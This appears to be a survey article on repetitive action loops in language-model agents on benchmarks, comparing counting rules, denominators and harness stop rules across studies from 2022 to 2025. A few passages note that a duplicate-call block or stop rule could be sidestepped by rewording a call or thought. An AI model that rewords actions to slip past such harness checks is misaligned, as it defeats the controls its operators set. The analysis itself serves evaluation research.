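# Repetitive action loops in language-model agents on benchmarks

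## What an action loop is and how it is counted

An action loop is a failure in which a language-model agent repeats an action, or a short series of actions, without gaining new information or getting closer to finishing its task. A coding agent may send the same edit five times and get the same error each time, or a web agent may keep clicking a button that does nothing. The loop often continues until the agent runs out of steps. Researchers who run agents on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a check of the outcome) call this behaviour repetition, retry loops or getting stuck, among other names, and they have counted it in several incompatible ways. A report that an agent loops in 30% of its runs is therefore not very informative unless it also gives the counting rule.

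### How an agent run works

A language model only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside a program called a harness. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, reads an action from the reply, executes it and returns the result, which is called the observation. An action may be a shell command, a file edit, a click or a function call with arguments. An observation may be command output, an error message, the text of a web page or a screenshot. A step is one action and its observation, a run is one attempt at one task, and a trajectory is the full record of a run.

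Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, puts the bookkeeping into one line. At step t the model receives a context Cₜ, which the harness assembles from its standing instructions, the goal and the transcript so far. The model writes an action aₜ, the environment returns an observation oₜ along with a flag for success or failure, and then

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

where ⊕ means appending to the transcript. After a failed edit, then, the model's next input contains that edit word for word, followed by the error. Nothing in this scheme stops the model from writing the same edit again. The pattern goes back to ReAct, a 2022 method that alternates actions with observations, and according to Gumaan nearly every agent framework since has kept it. On long runs the transcript can outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and many harnesses then summarize or delete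 earlier steps. This is context compression. It bears on loops because it can remove the record of an action from the model's input.

A run ends when the agent submits an answer or hits a limit. Usually the limit is a number of steps. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) allowed 30 in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, and Gumaan allowed six. Some evaluators instead limit tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a test by government AI institutes, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2.5 or 5 million tokens per attempt at computer-security puzzles. Either kind of limit caps how long a loop can last.

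### Three benchmarks

SWE-bench gives the agent the source code of a real open-source Python project and the text of a GitHub issue about it. The agent has to change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works and whether it broke anything else. The agent typically searches for the right file, reads it, edits it and runs something to check the edit, so almost every action is a text command with a text reply. Many studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers checked.

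WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, a content management system and a map. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. In Shahnovsky and Dror's setup, the agent reads each page as an accessibility tree, a simplified, numbered list of the page's links, buttons and text fields. It acts by clicking, scrolling or typing into a numbered element. If a click has no effect, the agent sees the same tree again.

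OSWorld gives the agent a full desktop computer, running in a virtual machine, with programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. A task might ask for a change to a spreadsheet or to a system setting. The agent usually works from screenshots and sends mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and a script then checks the state of the machine. Repetition is harder to define here than in a terminal because clicks often go to screen coordinates, and two clicks a pixel apart are practically the same action even though their text differs.

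### Repetition that is not an action loop

Language models can also repeat a sentence over and over within a single reply. Gumaan cites work from 2022 showing that each copy in the context makes another copy more likely. Action loops may share some of that mechanism, but in an action loop the environment responds between repeats, usually with evidence that the action did not work.

Repeated reasoning is also distinct from repeated actions, since an agent can restate its plan almost verbatim and still send a different command. Seah and colleagues compared the reasoning an agent wrote at consecutive steps and flagged pairs with a Jaccard similarity (the content two texts share divided by all the content that appears in either) above 75%. In their data, the figures for repeated reasoning and repeated actions differed widely for the same model.

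*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes "infinite agentic loops", which are code paths where agent software can keep triggering model or tool calls because no effective limit applies. The paper's tool, IAL-Scan, looks for such paths in source code without running it. It reported 74 suspected cases in 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one confirmed case, the code calls the model again for as long as the model's reply requests a tool, with no maximum number of calls and no timeout. Each web search adds messages to the history, so every call is longer than the last.

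That is a defect in the software, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an action loop. A model running inside that code may well stop after one search, while a model in a harness with a strict 30-step limit can use 25 of those steps clicking one dead button. Hou and colleagues excluded lack of progress that cannot be detected from source code alone, which is the behaviour that benchmark studies of looping agents examine. Their 68 cases therefore do not show how often agents loop.

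Useful repetition is the hardest thing to separate from a loop. Programmers rerun the same tests after every edit because the output may change. An agent that clicks "next page" ten times issues ten identical actions but reads ten different pages. Comparing observations distinguishes both cases from loops, but it misses others. An agent waiting for a long job may check its status four times and get the same reply each time, though each reply is still informative. An agent may also reopen a file because context compression has deleted the earlier view, in which case the observation is new to the model even though it already appears in the trajectory.

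### Rules for spotting a repeat

The most explicit definition comes from Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, who developed a method for training agents on their own loops. They give each step a signature,

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

where aₜ is the tool call, oₜ is the observation, and κ puts the call into a standard form so that differences of formatting drop out. Step t is a repeat if its signature matches that of any earlier step:

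sₜ = 1 if xₜ = xᵢ for some i < t, and sₜ = 0 otherwise.

A run loops if sₜ = 1 at least once, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop. A repeated call that returns a new observation does not count. Before any training, about 30% of the repeated calls by the small model Qwen3-8B returned something new, and a rule that ignored observations would have counted those calls.

The rule's main advantage is that it finds repeats however far apart they are. But it puts a run with one redundant look at a file in the same category as a run with 25 identical clicks. It can also miss repeats, because the standard form applies only to the call. A test program that prints its own running time can return a different observation every time and so never be counted. The rule can also count useful calls as repeats, because many shell commands print nothing when they succeed. Clearing out old build files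 before each of three builds gives the same call and the same empty observation three times, though each call did some work.

Seah and colleagues used a rule that is easier to apply, which counts a loop when the agent calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns. They took this as a sign that the agent is stuck and unable to process feedback, but the rule alone cannot establish that because it ignores observations. In their own example, an agent types HEAD NORTH into a terminal session three times. If the terminal was running a text game, those commands might have taken the agent to three different rooms. The rule can also miss loops, since a single different action in between resets the count.

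Shahnovsky and Dror call an action repetitive if it is identical to the one before it, so two identical actions in a row are enough. Their worked example does not quite match this definition. In it, an agent clicks the same filter twice in six actions, and they count both clicks as repetitive, giving two out of six. By their definition the count should be one, because only the second click repeats the action before it.

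Gumaan takes a narrower approach and looks only at actions that failed. The exact repeat rate is the share of failed actions in a run that match, byte for byte, an action that had already failed in that run. The canonical repeat rate is calculated the same way, but only after parsing each call and sorting its named arguments, so a call still counts as a repeat if its arguments are merely reordered. Gumaan needed the canonical rate because one of the harnesses under test blocked exact repeats, and a model could have got around the block by rewording the call. Neither rate includes pointless repeats of actions that worked, such as opening the same file again and again.

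All of the consecutive rules miss an agent that alternates between actions, such as opening and closing a menu until the budget runs out, because no action equals the one before it. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (Qiu, Mower and colleagues, 2026) counts these cycles in agents built on diffusion language models, which fill in many words in parallel, where ordinary models write from left to right. Each complete occurrence of the repeating unit after the first is one retry. If A and B are different actions, AAAAAA has five retries and ABABABAB has three. Because the unit in the second pattern is the pair, eight steps of alternating score lower than six steps of plain repetition, even if the agent is just as stuck.

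The remaining method is to read the trajectories, and when there are many, the reader is usually another language model, called an LLM judge. Seah and colleagues used one on part of their transcripts to look for "repetitive actions", alongside their mechanical rule. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, includes the label "step repetition" for agents needlessly redoing completed steps. A judge can catch repetition that string matching misses, such as five differently worded searches for the same function, and can avoid counting a test rerun as a loop. But its threshold for "repetitive" depends on how the model interprets the prompt, and Seah and colleagues warn that their scans include both false positives and false negatives.

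### What the count is divided by

The same agent can have several correct figures for how common its loops are, depending on the denominator. Chen and colleagues divide looping runs by all runs, as do Seah and colleagues, who use a three-in-a-row rule. Studies of why agents fail often look only at failed runs. Studies that use failure labels may report each label as a share of all labels, and one run can carry several. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 runs, and 20 of the 100 contain a loop, including 14 of the failed runs. Loops then occur in 20% of all runs and 35% of failed runs. If a judge assigns 80 failure labels in total, including one repetition label for each of those 14 failed runs, repetition makes up 17.5% of labels.

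The share of runs counted as containing a loop also depends on how long the runs are. If every step had a 1% chance of being a repeat, independently of the others, about 10% of ten-step runs and about 63% of hundred-step runs would contain at least one. Real repeats are surely not independent, but when one repeat is enough for a run to count, a longer run still has more chances to be counted. This complicates any comparison between an old model that stopped early and a new one that works for hours.

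Dividing by steps avoids that problem but creates others. Shahnovsky and Dror calculate the share of repetitive steps in each task, average over tasks, and subtract the result from 1, so a higher "repetitiveness rate" means less repetition. Averaging by task gives short runs as much weight as long ones. With two repeats in a 4-step run and three in a 30-step run, the average share is 30%, whereas pooling the steps gives 5 out of 34, or about 15%. Qiu and colleagues divide retries by the full budget of 30 interaction steps even if the agent finished sooner, so a short run scores low almost regardless of what the agent did.

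If repeats are counted as a share of failed actions, the rate cannot reach 100%, because the first failure cannot be a repeat. An agent that makes the same failing call on all six of its steps scores 5 out of 6, or about 83%. The rate can also look alarming when only one step was wasted, since an agent that fails twice in a run, with the same call both times, scores 50%.

### One run under several rules

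The following run is invented, but every step in it is ordinary for a coding agent.

1. Search for a function.
2. Edit a file. The edit fails.
3. The same edit, the same error.
4. The same edit, the same error.
5. View the file.
6. The same edit with its arguments in a different order. The same error.
7. View the file again, with the same result.
8. A different edit, which works.
9. Run the tests. They fail.
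10. Another edit, which also works.
11. Run the same tests, with new output: they pass.
12. Submit.

| Rule | Steps that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same canonical call and same observation as any earlier step | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 4 of 12 steps |
| Same canonical call as any earlier step, whatever the observation | 3, 4, 6, 7, 11 | 5 of 12 steps |
| Same exact call as any earlier step, whatever the observation | 3, 4, 7, 11 | 4 of 12 steps |
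| Same exact call as the step just before | 3, 4 | 2 of 12 steps |
| Exact repeat of a failed action | 3, 4 | 2 of 4 failed actions |
| Canonical repeat of a failed action | 3, 4, 6 | 3 of 4 failed actions |
| Same exact call three times in a row | 2 to 4 | The run loops |
| Same exact call and observation four times in a row | None | The run does not loop |

Two of the rules flag 4 of the 12 steps, but not the same four. One includes the reordered edit at step 6, while the other misses it and includes the test rerun at step 11, which was good practice. Seah and colleagues also report redundant calls, meaning total calls minus distinct calls. Here that is 12 minus 8, or 4, and the test rerun is again one of them.

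The failed-action rows depend on what counts as failure. In the table, the test command at step 9 counts as a successful action because it ran correctly and reported that the code was still broken. A harness that used the command's exit code would probably record a failure, which would bring the number of failed actions to five and lower the rates to 2 of 5 and 3 of 5.

The order of steps also matters. If the file view moved from step 5 to step 4, it would interrupt the three identical edits, and the run would no longer loop under the three-in-a-row rule. The count of canonical repeats with the same observation would stay at four. In the original order, steps 4 to 7 also form an alternating cycle (edit, view, edit, view) if argument order is ignored. Qiu and colleagues' counting rule adds one retry for this cycle to the two from the repeated edits, assuming step 4 can belong to both patterns.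 The total is three retries, or 10% of a 30-step budget.

The agent in this run recovered. If its final code passes the hidden tests, the run counts as a success, and a study of only failed runs will exclude it.

### Stop rules

Many harnesses have a stop rule that ends or interrupts a run after a set number of repeats, which saves money but also changes the data. When Shahnovsky and Dror ran WebArena's own agent, the harness halted a run if the agent repeated the same action more than three times on the same observation or produced three invalid actions in a row. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a similar rule. According to Chen and colleagues, it labels an agent "stuck" after four consecutive steps with an identical action and an identical result. An early version of such a rule appeared in Reflexion, a 2023 method by Noah Shinn and colleagues in which an agent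 writes a critique of its failed attempt and then tries again. Repeating an action and getting the same response was one of the signals that the attempt had gone wrong and the agent should write its critique.

A stop rule lowers some measures of looping more than others. Suppose an agent has 30 steps, first clicks a dead button at step 6 and then keeps clicking it. With no stop rule, steps 7 to 30 are all repeats, which is 24 of 30 steps, or 80%. If the harness halts the run at the fourth identical click, the trajectory ends at step 9 with three repeats in nine steps, or 33%. Divided by the full budget, the figure falls from 80% to 10%. The loop rate of Chen and colleagues stays the same, because one repeat is enough for the run to count. Gumaan also reports the share of runs that end in a loop, defined as using up the step budget after repeating an action. The halted run would not count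 as ending in a loop, because it does not use up its budget.

Stop rules also affect which loops appear in the data. A rule that halts a run after four identical steps doesn't catch an agent that alternates between two actions, so the long loops that remain will tend to be alternating ones. Some halted runs would have recovered. In the invented run above, a harness that stopped after three identical edits would have ended the run at step 4, four steps before the edit that worked, and turned a possible success into a failure with a loop.

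A harness can also refuse a duplicate call without ending the run. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that returns the earlier result whenever the agent proposes a call it has already made. With the blocker in place, the agent kept proposing duplicate calls about as often as before. The researchers could detect this only because they counted proposed calls as well as executed ones.

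## 2022 to 2024: the first reports of looping agents

The early reports of looping are short passages in papers on other subjects, usually a new agent method or benchmark. Most describe the behaviour without counting how often it occurred. They cover models that were replaced years ago, so their figures don't show how often current agents loop, but they show several forms that loops take.

### Question answering in 2022

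In the ReAct method, the model writes short "thoughts" between actions about what to do next. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested it in *ReAct* with PaLM-540B, a Google model now long out of date. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The agent could search for a page, look up a string on the page or finish with an answer, and it had seven steps per question.

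To find out why runs failed, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect ReAct runs and labelled them by hand. They did the same for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons but takes no actions. Reasoning errors made up 47% of the ReAct failures and 16% of the chain-of-thought failures. The label covered wrong reasoning in general and explicitly included failing to recover from repetitive steps. The researchers described a frequent pattern, specific to ReAct, in which the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop.

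They did not report how many of the roughly 23 or 24 runs in the 47% were loops. Some loops may also have been given another label. For example, an agent that repeated a search with no useful results could have been counted in the 23% of failures that the researchers attributed to search results.

They suspected that greedy decoding caused the loops. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it has no random variation that might break a repeating pattern. They suggested other decoding methods but did not test them.

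Agents can also get stuck this way without writing thoughts. In the paper's example from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent moves around a simulated house and handles objects, an agent that wrote no thoughts failed to register that a sink basin held no pepper shaker and kept producing actions based on objects that weren't there.

### Runs that reach the turn limit

A year later, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) ran 27 models on 1,091 test problems from eight environments. The models, all now obsolete, ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The paper sorted runs by how they ended. A run counted as "completed" if it ended normally, even if the answer was wrong. Other runs stopped because the agent broke the required format, chose an invalid action or exceeded the model's context window.

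The remaining category was "task limit exceeded", which combined two things. An agent fell into it by using up its maximum number of turns, or by starting to generate the same output for many turns. Liu and colleagues found that this was the main reason for incomplete runs and took it as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. The share varied enormously between environments:

| Environment | What the agent does | Estimated turns per problem | Task limit exceeded |
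|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Works out a story by asking yes-or-no questions | 25 | 82.5% |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions from a large store of linked facts | 15 | 67.9% |
| Web browsing | Picks the next element to use on a web page | 10 | 35.0% |
| Web shopping | Finds and buys a product that fits a description | 5 | 27.8% |
| Operating system | Works in a Linux terminal | 8 | 23.9% |
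| Household (ALFWorld) | Finds, cleans and moves objects | 35 | 22.1% |
| Database | Writes SQL queries | 5 | 8.0% |
| Digital card game | Plays battles against another program | 30 | 0.0% |

These figures don't measure how often agents loop. The puzzle score is how much of the story the agent has uncovered when its rounds run out, and an agent can reach the limit after asking 25 different, sensible questions. In web shopping, an agent that keeps opening new products and never clicks "buy now" also exceeds the limit without repeating itself.

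The category also misses some loops. In the household environment, 64.1% of runs ended with an invalid action, and an agent that kept trying the same impossible action could have been counted there. A run in which the agent looped for a while and then recovered counts as completed. On ALFWorld, *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) found repeated steps in successful runs as well as failed ones. It counts a step as repeated from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same state. By that measure, 1,429 of the 3,000 steps in the tested agent's failed tasks (47.6%) were repeated.

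Commercial models exceeded the task's turn limit in 24.9% of runs and open models in 36.9%. Open models also had more incomplete runs overall, 60.9% against 38.5%. The turn limit accounted for a similar share of incomplete runs in both groups, about 65% for commercial models and 61% for open ones.

### A loop around one cabinet

Liu and colleagues published a full transcript of GPT-3.5 looping on a household task, which was to put a clean bar of soap on the countertop. The agent went to cabinet 1, opened it and found only a cloth. It closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2, but it was still at cabinet 1, and the game returned a message that cabinet 1 was closed. The agent apologized, examined cabinet 1, opened it again and found the same cloth.

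It then repeated the same four actions, completing the cycle four times in total: close cabinet 1, examine cabinet 2, examine cabinet 1, open cabinet 1. It never sent the command "go to cabinet 2", which would have solved the problem. After the fourth round it left cabinet 1 open and sent "examine cabinet 2" three times in a row. The transcript ends there, after 21 actions, of which only five were distinct.

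The ending fits this environment's stop rule, which saved evaluation time by failing a run once the model had output identical content three times in a row. The rule did not trigger during the four rounds because consecutive actions always differed. Chen and colleagues' rule, which flags a call and observation that match a pair from anywhere earlier in the run, would have caught the loop at the sixth action, when the agent reopened the cabinet.

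The stop rule also compared everything the model wrote, including its thoughts, so an agent could repeat an action without triggering the rule by rewording a thought. If the model's output was badly formatted, the harness executed the valid action that most resembled it, so two different outputs could lead to the same action.

GPT-4 solved the same task. It went to each cabinet, then to the two sink basins and the toilet, and declared that the room contained no soap. After the game returned a message that nothing had happened, GPT-4 examined the toilet again and saw the same things as before, which was the run's one redundant look. It then tried the countertop, where the soap was. GPT-4 succeeded in 78% of household tasks and GPT-3.5 in 16%.

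By contrast, a series of similar attempts in a database example was not a loop. Claude 2 sent a query that failed because a column name contained spaces and needed backticks. It added them, but the database returned the same error code because the table name needed them too. The third query worked. The three queries differed by only a few characters, so a measure of text similarity would rate them as near-duplicates, although each revision fixed an actual mistake. The same measure would score the cabinet loop low if it compared only neighbouring outputs, since opening one cabinet and examining another are worded differently.

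Two features of the set-up may have encouraged repetition. The researchers used greedy decoding, and the harness kept only as many recent messages as fitted into about 3,500 tokens, so on a long run the agent's earlier actions could drop out of its context. Lost context probably doesn't explain the cabinet loop, which began within the first six actions. The researchers did not vary either setting.

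### Moving back and forth between web pages

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) extends WebArena with 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images, such as buying the cheapest red blanket in a category or finding a post that contains a certain picture. The tasks take place on a classifieds site, a shop and a discussion forum. The best agent in the main tests used GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. It solved 16.4% of the tasks, while people solved 88.7% of a sample.

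Koh and colleagues described agents moving in circles between pages as a common failure. An agent would look something up or open a page, fail at the next action, such as adding a product to the cart, and then go back and start over. In one classifieds task, the GPT-4V agent had to compare two makeup palettes open in separate browser tabs, and it spent most of its time switching between them.

Some switching is unavoidable in that task because the agent sees only one tab at a time. It becomes a loop once another look adds nothing useful, but a list of tab changes alone doesn't show when that happens. The researchers expected better tracking of past states and actions to help.

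They traced a second loop to a more specific cause. The task was to add South Korea's country code to the phone number in a user's account. The agent typed the corrected number into the field without deleting the old one, so the field held both. It then detected that the number was wrong and typed the correct one again, which made the entry longer. It repeated these two steps until it reached the maximum run length.

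A rule that requires an identical observation could easily miss this loop, because each attempt changed the field's contents and the agent saw a slightly different page. Each new page was further from the goal than the last. Many agents in the study made the same mistake of adding text to a field without clearing it, which often produced long, repetitive search queries or addresses.

Koh and colleagues called repeated actions frequent but gave no rate. They also reported agents that gave up too early, including one that stopped at its first step because the "add to cart" button was just below the visible part of the page. The best GPT-4V agent ended most of its runs in under ten steps, so on many tasks it had few steps in which to develop a long loop.

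### Missed clicks on the desktop

In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models including GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude 3 Opus, all now well out of date. Agents working from screenshots had the added difficulty of hitting the right spot on the screen. Each run was limited to 15 steps, and the best success rate was 12.2%, compared with 72.4% for people.

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed examples from GPT-4V agents in different settings and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. In many cases, the agent wrote a correct and detailed plan in its code comments but then clicked in the wrong place. This frequently led to repetitive clicking, in which the agent missed, adjusted its aim, missed again and used up too many of its steps. The 75% figure covers only inaccurate clicks, and the researchers did not report how many of the failures involved repetitive clicking.

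An exact-match count would miss much of this behaviour, because each adjusted click has new coordinates. The first few corrections also may not count as a loop, since adjusting one's aim after a miss is reasonable. In another failure, the agent was asked to reduce the brightness of a picture in GIMP, an image editor. It failed to identify the right menu and tried things at random until it ran out of steps.

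The researchers set these agents' sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 1.0 instead of using greedy decoding, and the agents still clicked repetitively. Greedy decoding therefore can't be the only cause of repetition, although adjusted clicks are a looser kind of repetition than the copied thoughts and actions that Yao and colleagues saw.

Limited memory was another possible cause of the loops. In the main experiments the model saw only the latest three observations and actions, so by step 6 a failed click from step 2 had disappeared from its input. Xie and colleagues argued that an agent with access to only the current screen will inevitably repeat its errors. On a tenth of the tasks they varied the number of past steps that GPT-4V could see. More history raised the success rate when the input included numbered boxes around the elements on the screen and a text list of them,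 but not when the model saw only plain screenshots. They measured success but not repetition, so the result is consistent with their explanation but does not confirm that the extra history prevented loops.

### The missing loop rate

By the spring of 2024, researchers had seen agents get stuck in text games, on websites and on a desktop, with models from more than one company. They did not yet share a definition of looping. Yao and colleagues meant repeated thoughts and actions, Liu and colleagues used a stop rule based on identical outputs, Koh and colleagues described cycles between pages, and Xie and colleagues included clicks that missed in slightly different places.

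These papers also don't give enough information to work out how often a particular model looped. None gives a loop rate even for GPT-4, which appears in several of them. Work on SWE-agent, a coding agent from the same year, came closer to a usable count because a failed edit leaves an error message in the trajectory.

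## From 2024: repeated commands and edits on SWE-bench

In 2024, coding agents struggled most with editing files, and the first usable statistics on their repetition are about edits.

### Why agents retry edits

Edit tools come in two common designs. With a line-range tool, the agent gives a start line, an end line and the replacement text. With a string-replacement tool, the agent gives the old text and the new text. The old text must match the file exactly, so the tool rejects the edit if a space is missing. It also rejects the edit if the old text occurs more than once in the file, because the target is ambiguous.

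A tool that edits by line range has no text to match, but it may check syntax. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) added such a check to the harness they designed around GPT-4 Turbo. After each edit, a linter (a program that finds errors in code without running it) checks the code. If it finds a serious error, such as wrong indentation or an extra bracket, the harness discards the edit, shows the agent the error and the code before and after the change, and prompts it to try again.

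In both designs, a rejected edit leaves the file unchanged, so the error message is the only new evidence about what went wrong. An agent that misreads it will probably send nearly the same edit again.

Yang and colleagues described agents that edited the same piece of code over and over even when every edit was accepted, usually because an earlier edit had put a syntax error into the file. They added the linter to stop this. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with the linter, 15.0% without it, and 10.3% when it had to edit with ordinary shell commands. These success rates don't show whether the linter made repeated edits rarer or just less damaging.

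Other parts of the harness affected repetition too. When a command printed nothing, such as one that deletes a file, agents often ran extra commands to check what it had done, so Yang and colleagues had the harness return a message confirming that the command had worked. They also tried a search tool that showed one result at a time. Agents tended to call "next" until they had seen every match, which could use up the budget. The success rate was 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% with no special search tool. Most counting rules would not flag these calls as a loop, because each returned a new result, but they used up the budget much as a loop would.

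The agent's instructions also included a tip against looping: a command that has failed once will fail again unless the agent changes it. This tip was in the agents' context throughout the runs that produced the following figures.

### Failed edits with GPT-4 Turbo

Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo on all 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench. They counted an edit command as failed if it raised a linting error. Two failed edits in a row can be different edits, since the agent may have fixed one error and introduced another. An edit with valid syntax counts as successful even if it does nothing to fix the bug.

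| | All runs | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,294 | 286 |
| Runs with at least one failed edit | 1,185 (51.7%) | 113 (39.5%) |
| Median failed edits in those runs | 3 | 2 |
| Most failed edits in one run | 33 | 26 |
| Series of failed edits that ended in recovery | 810 | 104 |
| Series that did not | 555 | 31 |
| Average failed edits before recovery | 2.2 | 2.03 |
| Average failed edits without recovery | 5.59 | 4.22 |

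(The paper prints 31.5% for the 113 solved runs, but 113 out of 286 is 39.5%.)

A run could cost at most $4, which paid for roughly 30 to 40 turns, so 33 failed edits took up nearly an entire run. One agent solved its task despite 26 failed edits.

An agent starting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually making it successfully. After one failed edit the chance was 57.2%, and it kept falling as failures accumulated. Yang and colleagues interpreted the remaining 42.8% as cases in which the agent never recovers, but they counted a series of failed edits as recovered only if the very next action was a successful edit. If the agent stopped to look at the file, the series counted as unrecovered, even if the agent then made the edit correctly. The three identical edits in the invented run tabulated earlier would count as unrecovered, although the agent fixes the code a few steps later.

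The falling odds also don't prove that each failure makes the next one more likely. Suppose 90% of edits are easy and 10% are hard, and every attempt has a 90% chance of success on an easy edit and a 20% chance on a hard one. First attempts then succeed 83% of the time. Among edits that have failed once, nearly half are hard, so second attempts succeed only 57% of the time. Third attempts succeed 29% of the time. The odds fall because most easy edits succeed early and drop out. To separate this effect from a real effect of failure, researchers would have to change what the agent sees after a failed edit and compare the results.

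The sequences of actions are consistent with agents getting stuck. Yang and colleagues found that after four edits in a row, or four scrolls down a file, agents typically edited or scrolled again. The model ran at temperature zero, which amounts to the greedy decoding that Yao and colleagues had suspected of causing loops in ReAct. In a small test on 37 development tasks, a temperature of 0.2 didn't improve GPT-4 Turbo's success rate, but the test didn't measure repetition.

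In a separate analysis of failures, the researchers used GPT-4o to assign one of nine labels to each of 248 unsolved runs on SWE-bench Lite. It labeled 23.4% of them, or about 58, "failed edit recovery", meaning that the agent got stuck in a loop of failing edits. That is at least 19% of all 300 runs, since the solved runs were not labeled.

GPT-4o, the judge, gave the same labels as the researchers on 13 of the 15 validation runs (87%). With so few runs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

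### Sorting repeated edits by cause

In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched 4,000 trajectories for several ways an edit can go wrong besides linting errors. (This group, led by Shuyang Liu, is separate from the one behind *AgentBench*.) They ran SWE-agent and OpenHands with the same four models, all since superseded: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Devstral Small, a coding model with 24 billion parameters. Each of the eight combinations attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once.

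The researchers' software turns a trajectory into a graph. Each distinct action (a command with its arguments) becomes a point, and an arrow leads from each action to the next. When the agent repeats an action, the arrow goes back to an existing point, and the software counts a loop. The software first splits chained shell commands so it can find repeats inside them. The count ignores observations, and Liu and colleagues note that it can't distinguish useful from wasted effort.

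Unsolved runs generally had larger graphs with more backward arrows. These differences were statistically significant for most combinations, but not for those with Claude Sonnet 4. That model ran several rounds of tests even when its fix was correct, so a high count of backward arrows didn't reliably indicate failure.

To identify wasteful behaviour, the researchers examined 15% of the graphs by hand, half from solved runs and half from unsolved ones. They then defined nine patterns that software could look for in the rest. Five concern edits:

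| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Unresolved retry | Several consecutive edits to one file fail, and none succeeds later |
| String not found | The old text does not exist in the file |
| Edit with no effect | The old and new text are identical |
| Ambiguous target | The old text occurs in more than one place |
| Edit reversion | The agent undoes an earlier successful edit |

Only the first pattern requires repetition. A single edit can fail because the text it is meant to replace is not in the file, and the agent may get it right on the next attempt. Reverting an edit can also be sensible. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-V3 changed a file, saw several tests fail and restored the original. The sequence would become a loop if the agent then made the same change again.

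The other four patterns involve reading code, such as reopening the same file or viewing overlapping ranges of lines. In one run, DeepSeek-V3 viewed lines 2820 to 2850 of a file, then 2827 to 2850, then 2827 to 2900, apparently to find where a function ended. The first view had already shown every line in the second. An exact-match rule would miss this repetition because the line numbers differ.

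None of the nine patterns concerns testing. The software flagged repeated actions in the testing phase, but the researchers checked them by hand and judged none to be wasteful. This is good evidence that counting every repeated command as a loop will overstate how often coding agents loop.

Unsolved runs contained more of these inefficiencies, but solved runs had many too. In one solved task, Devstral Small in SWE-agent changed a file line by line and then repeated a failed edit twice. It then reopened the file, edited a different block, ran its test and submitted a correct fix after 15 steps. DeepSeek-V3 solved the same task in nine steps with a single edit but never tested its fix.

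The most extreme case was another run by Devstral Small in SWE-agent. The agent sent 183 string-replacement commands for one file, `utils.py`. All of them failed, and the agent stopped only when it reached its cost limit.

The limit was $2, so each attempt cost about one cent at most. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo had twice the budget, but that covered only 30 to 40 turns. Under a spending limit, a cheap model can stay in a loop much longer than an expensive one, so the lengths of their longest loops are weak evidence of which is more likely to get stuck. OpenHands' stop rule would have ended this run early if the edits and their results were identical, but not if the agent had changed a character each time.

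Liu and colleagues also tested whether outside feedback could help agents recover from problems. A monitor checked SWE-agent during the run and sent it a message when it detected a problem, for instance that the agent might be stuck searching for the bug. The researchers tried this on 86 cases in which problems had persisted across several runs. With the monitor, 94.1% of the new runs were free of the problems, and the share of solved tasks rose by 11.9% on average. Some of these problems were skipped tests rather than loops, so the 94.1% doesn't measure how often the monitor prevented loops. The result does suggest that the models could often do better when something other than another error message prompted them to change course.

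### Which models got stuck on SWE-Bench Pro

Only one of the four models in Liu and colleagues' study came from a leading American company. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) compared more such models on harder tasks. Its tasks require larger changes than SWE-bench's, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. The failure analysis used SWE-agent on the 731 public tasks, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per run.

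GPT-5 was the judge. For each unsolved run, it read the last 20 turns, wrote a paragraph of reasoning and chose one label. The researchers used 20 turns because this produced labels that matched human labels better than using 10 or 40 did. They cited the 87% agreement from *SWE-agent* to support the method, but that figure came from 15 runs, a different judge and different labels.

The results separate runs where the agent submitted a solution from runs where it did not, and "stuck in loop" appears only in the second group. The last column below shows the share recalculated over all the failed runs in the paper's table.

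| Model | Failed runs | Ended without submission | Stuck in loop | Share of runs without submission | Share of all failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 533 | 298 | 101 | 33.9% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 643 | 339 | 67 | 19.8% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 689 | 178 | 6 | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 712 | 335 | 7 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 541 | 394 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 789 | 220 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

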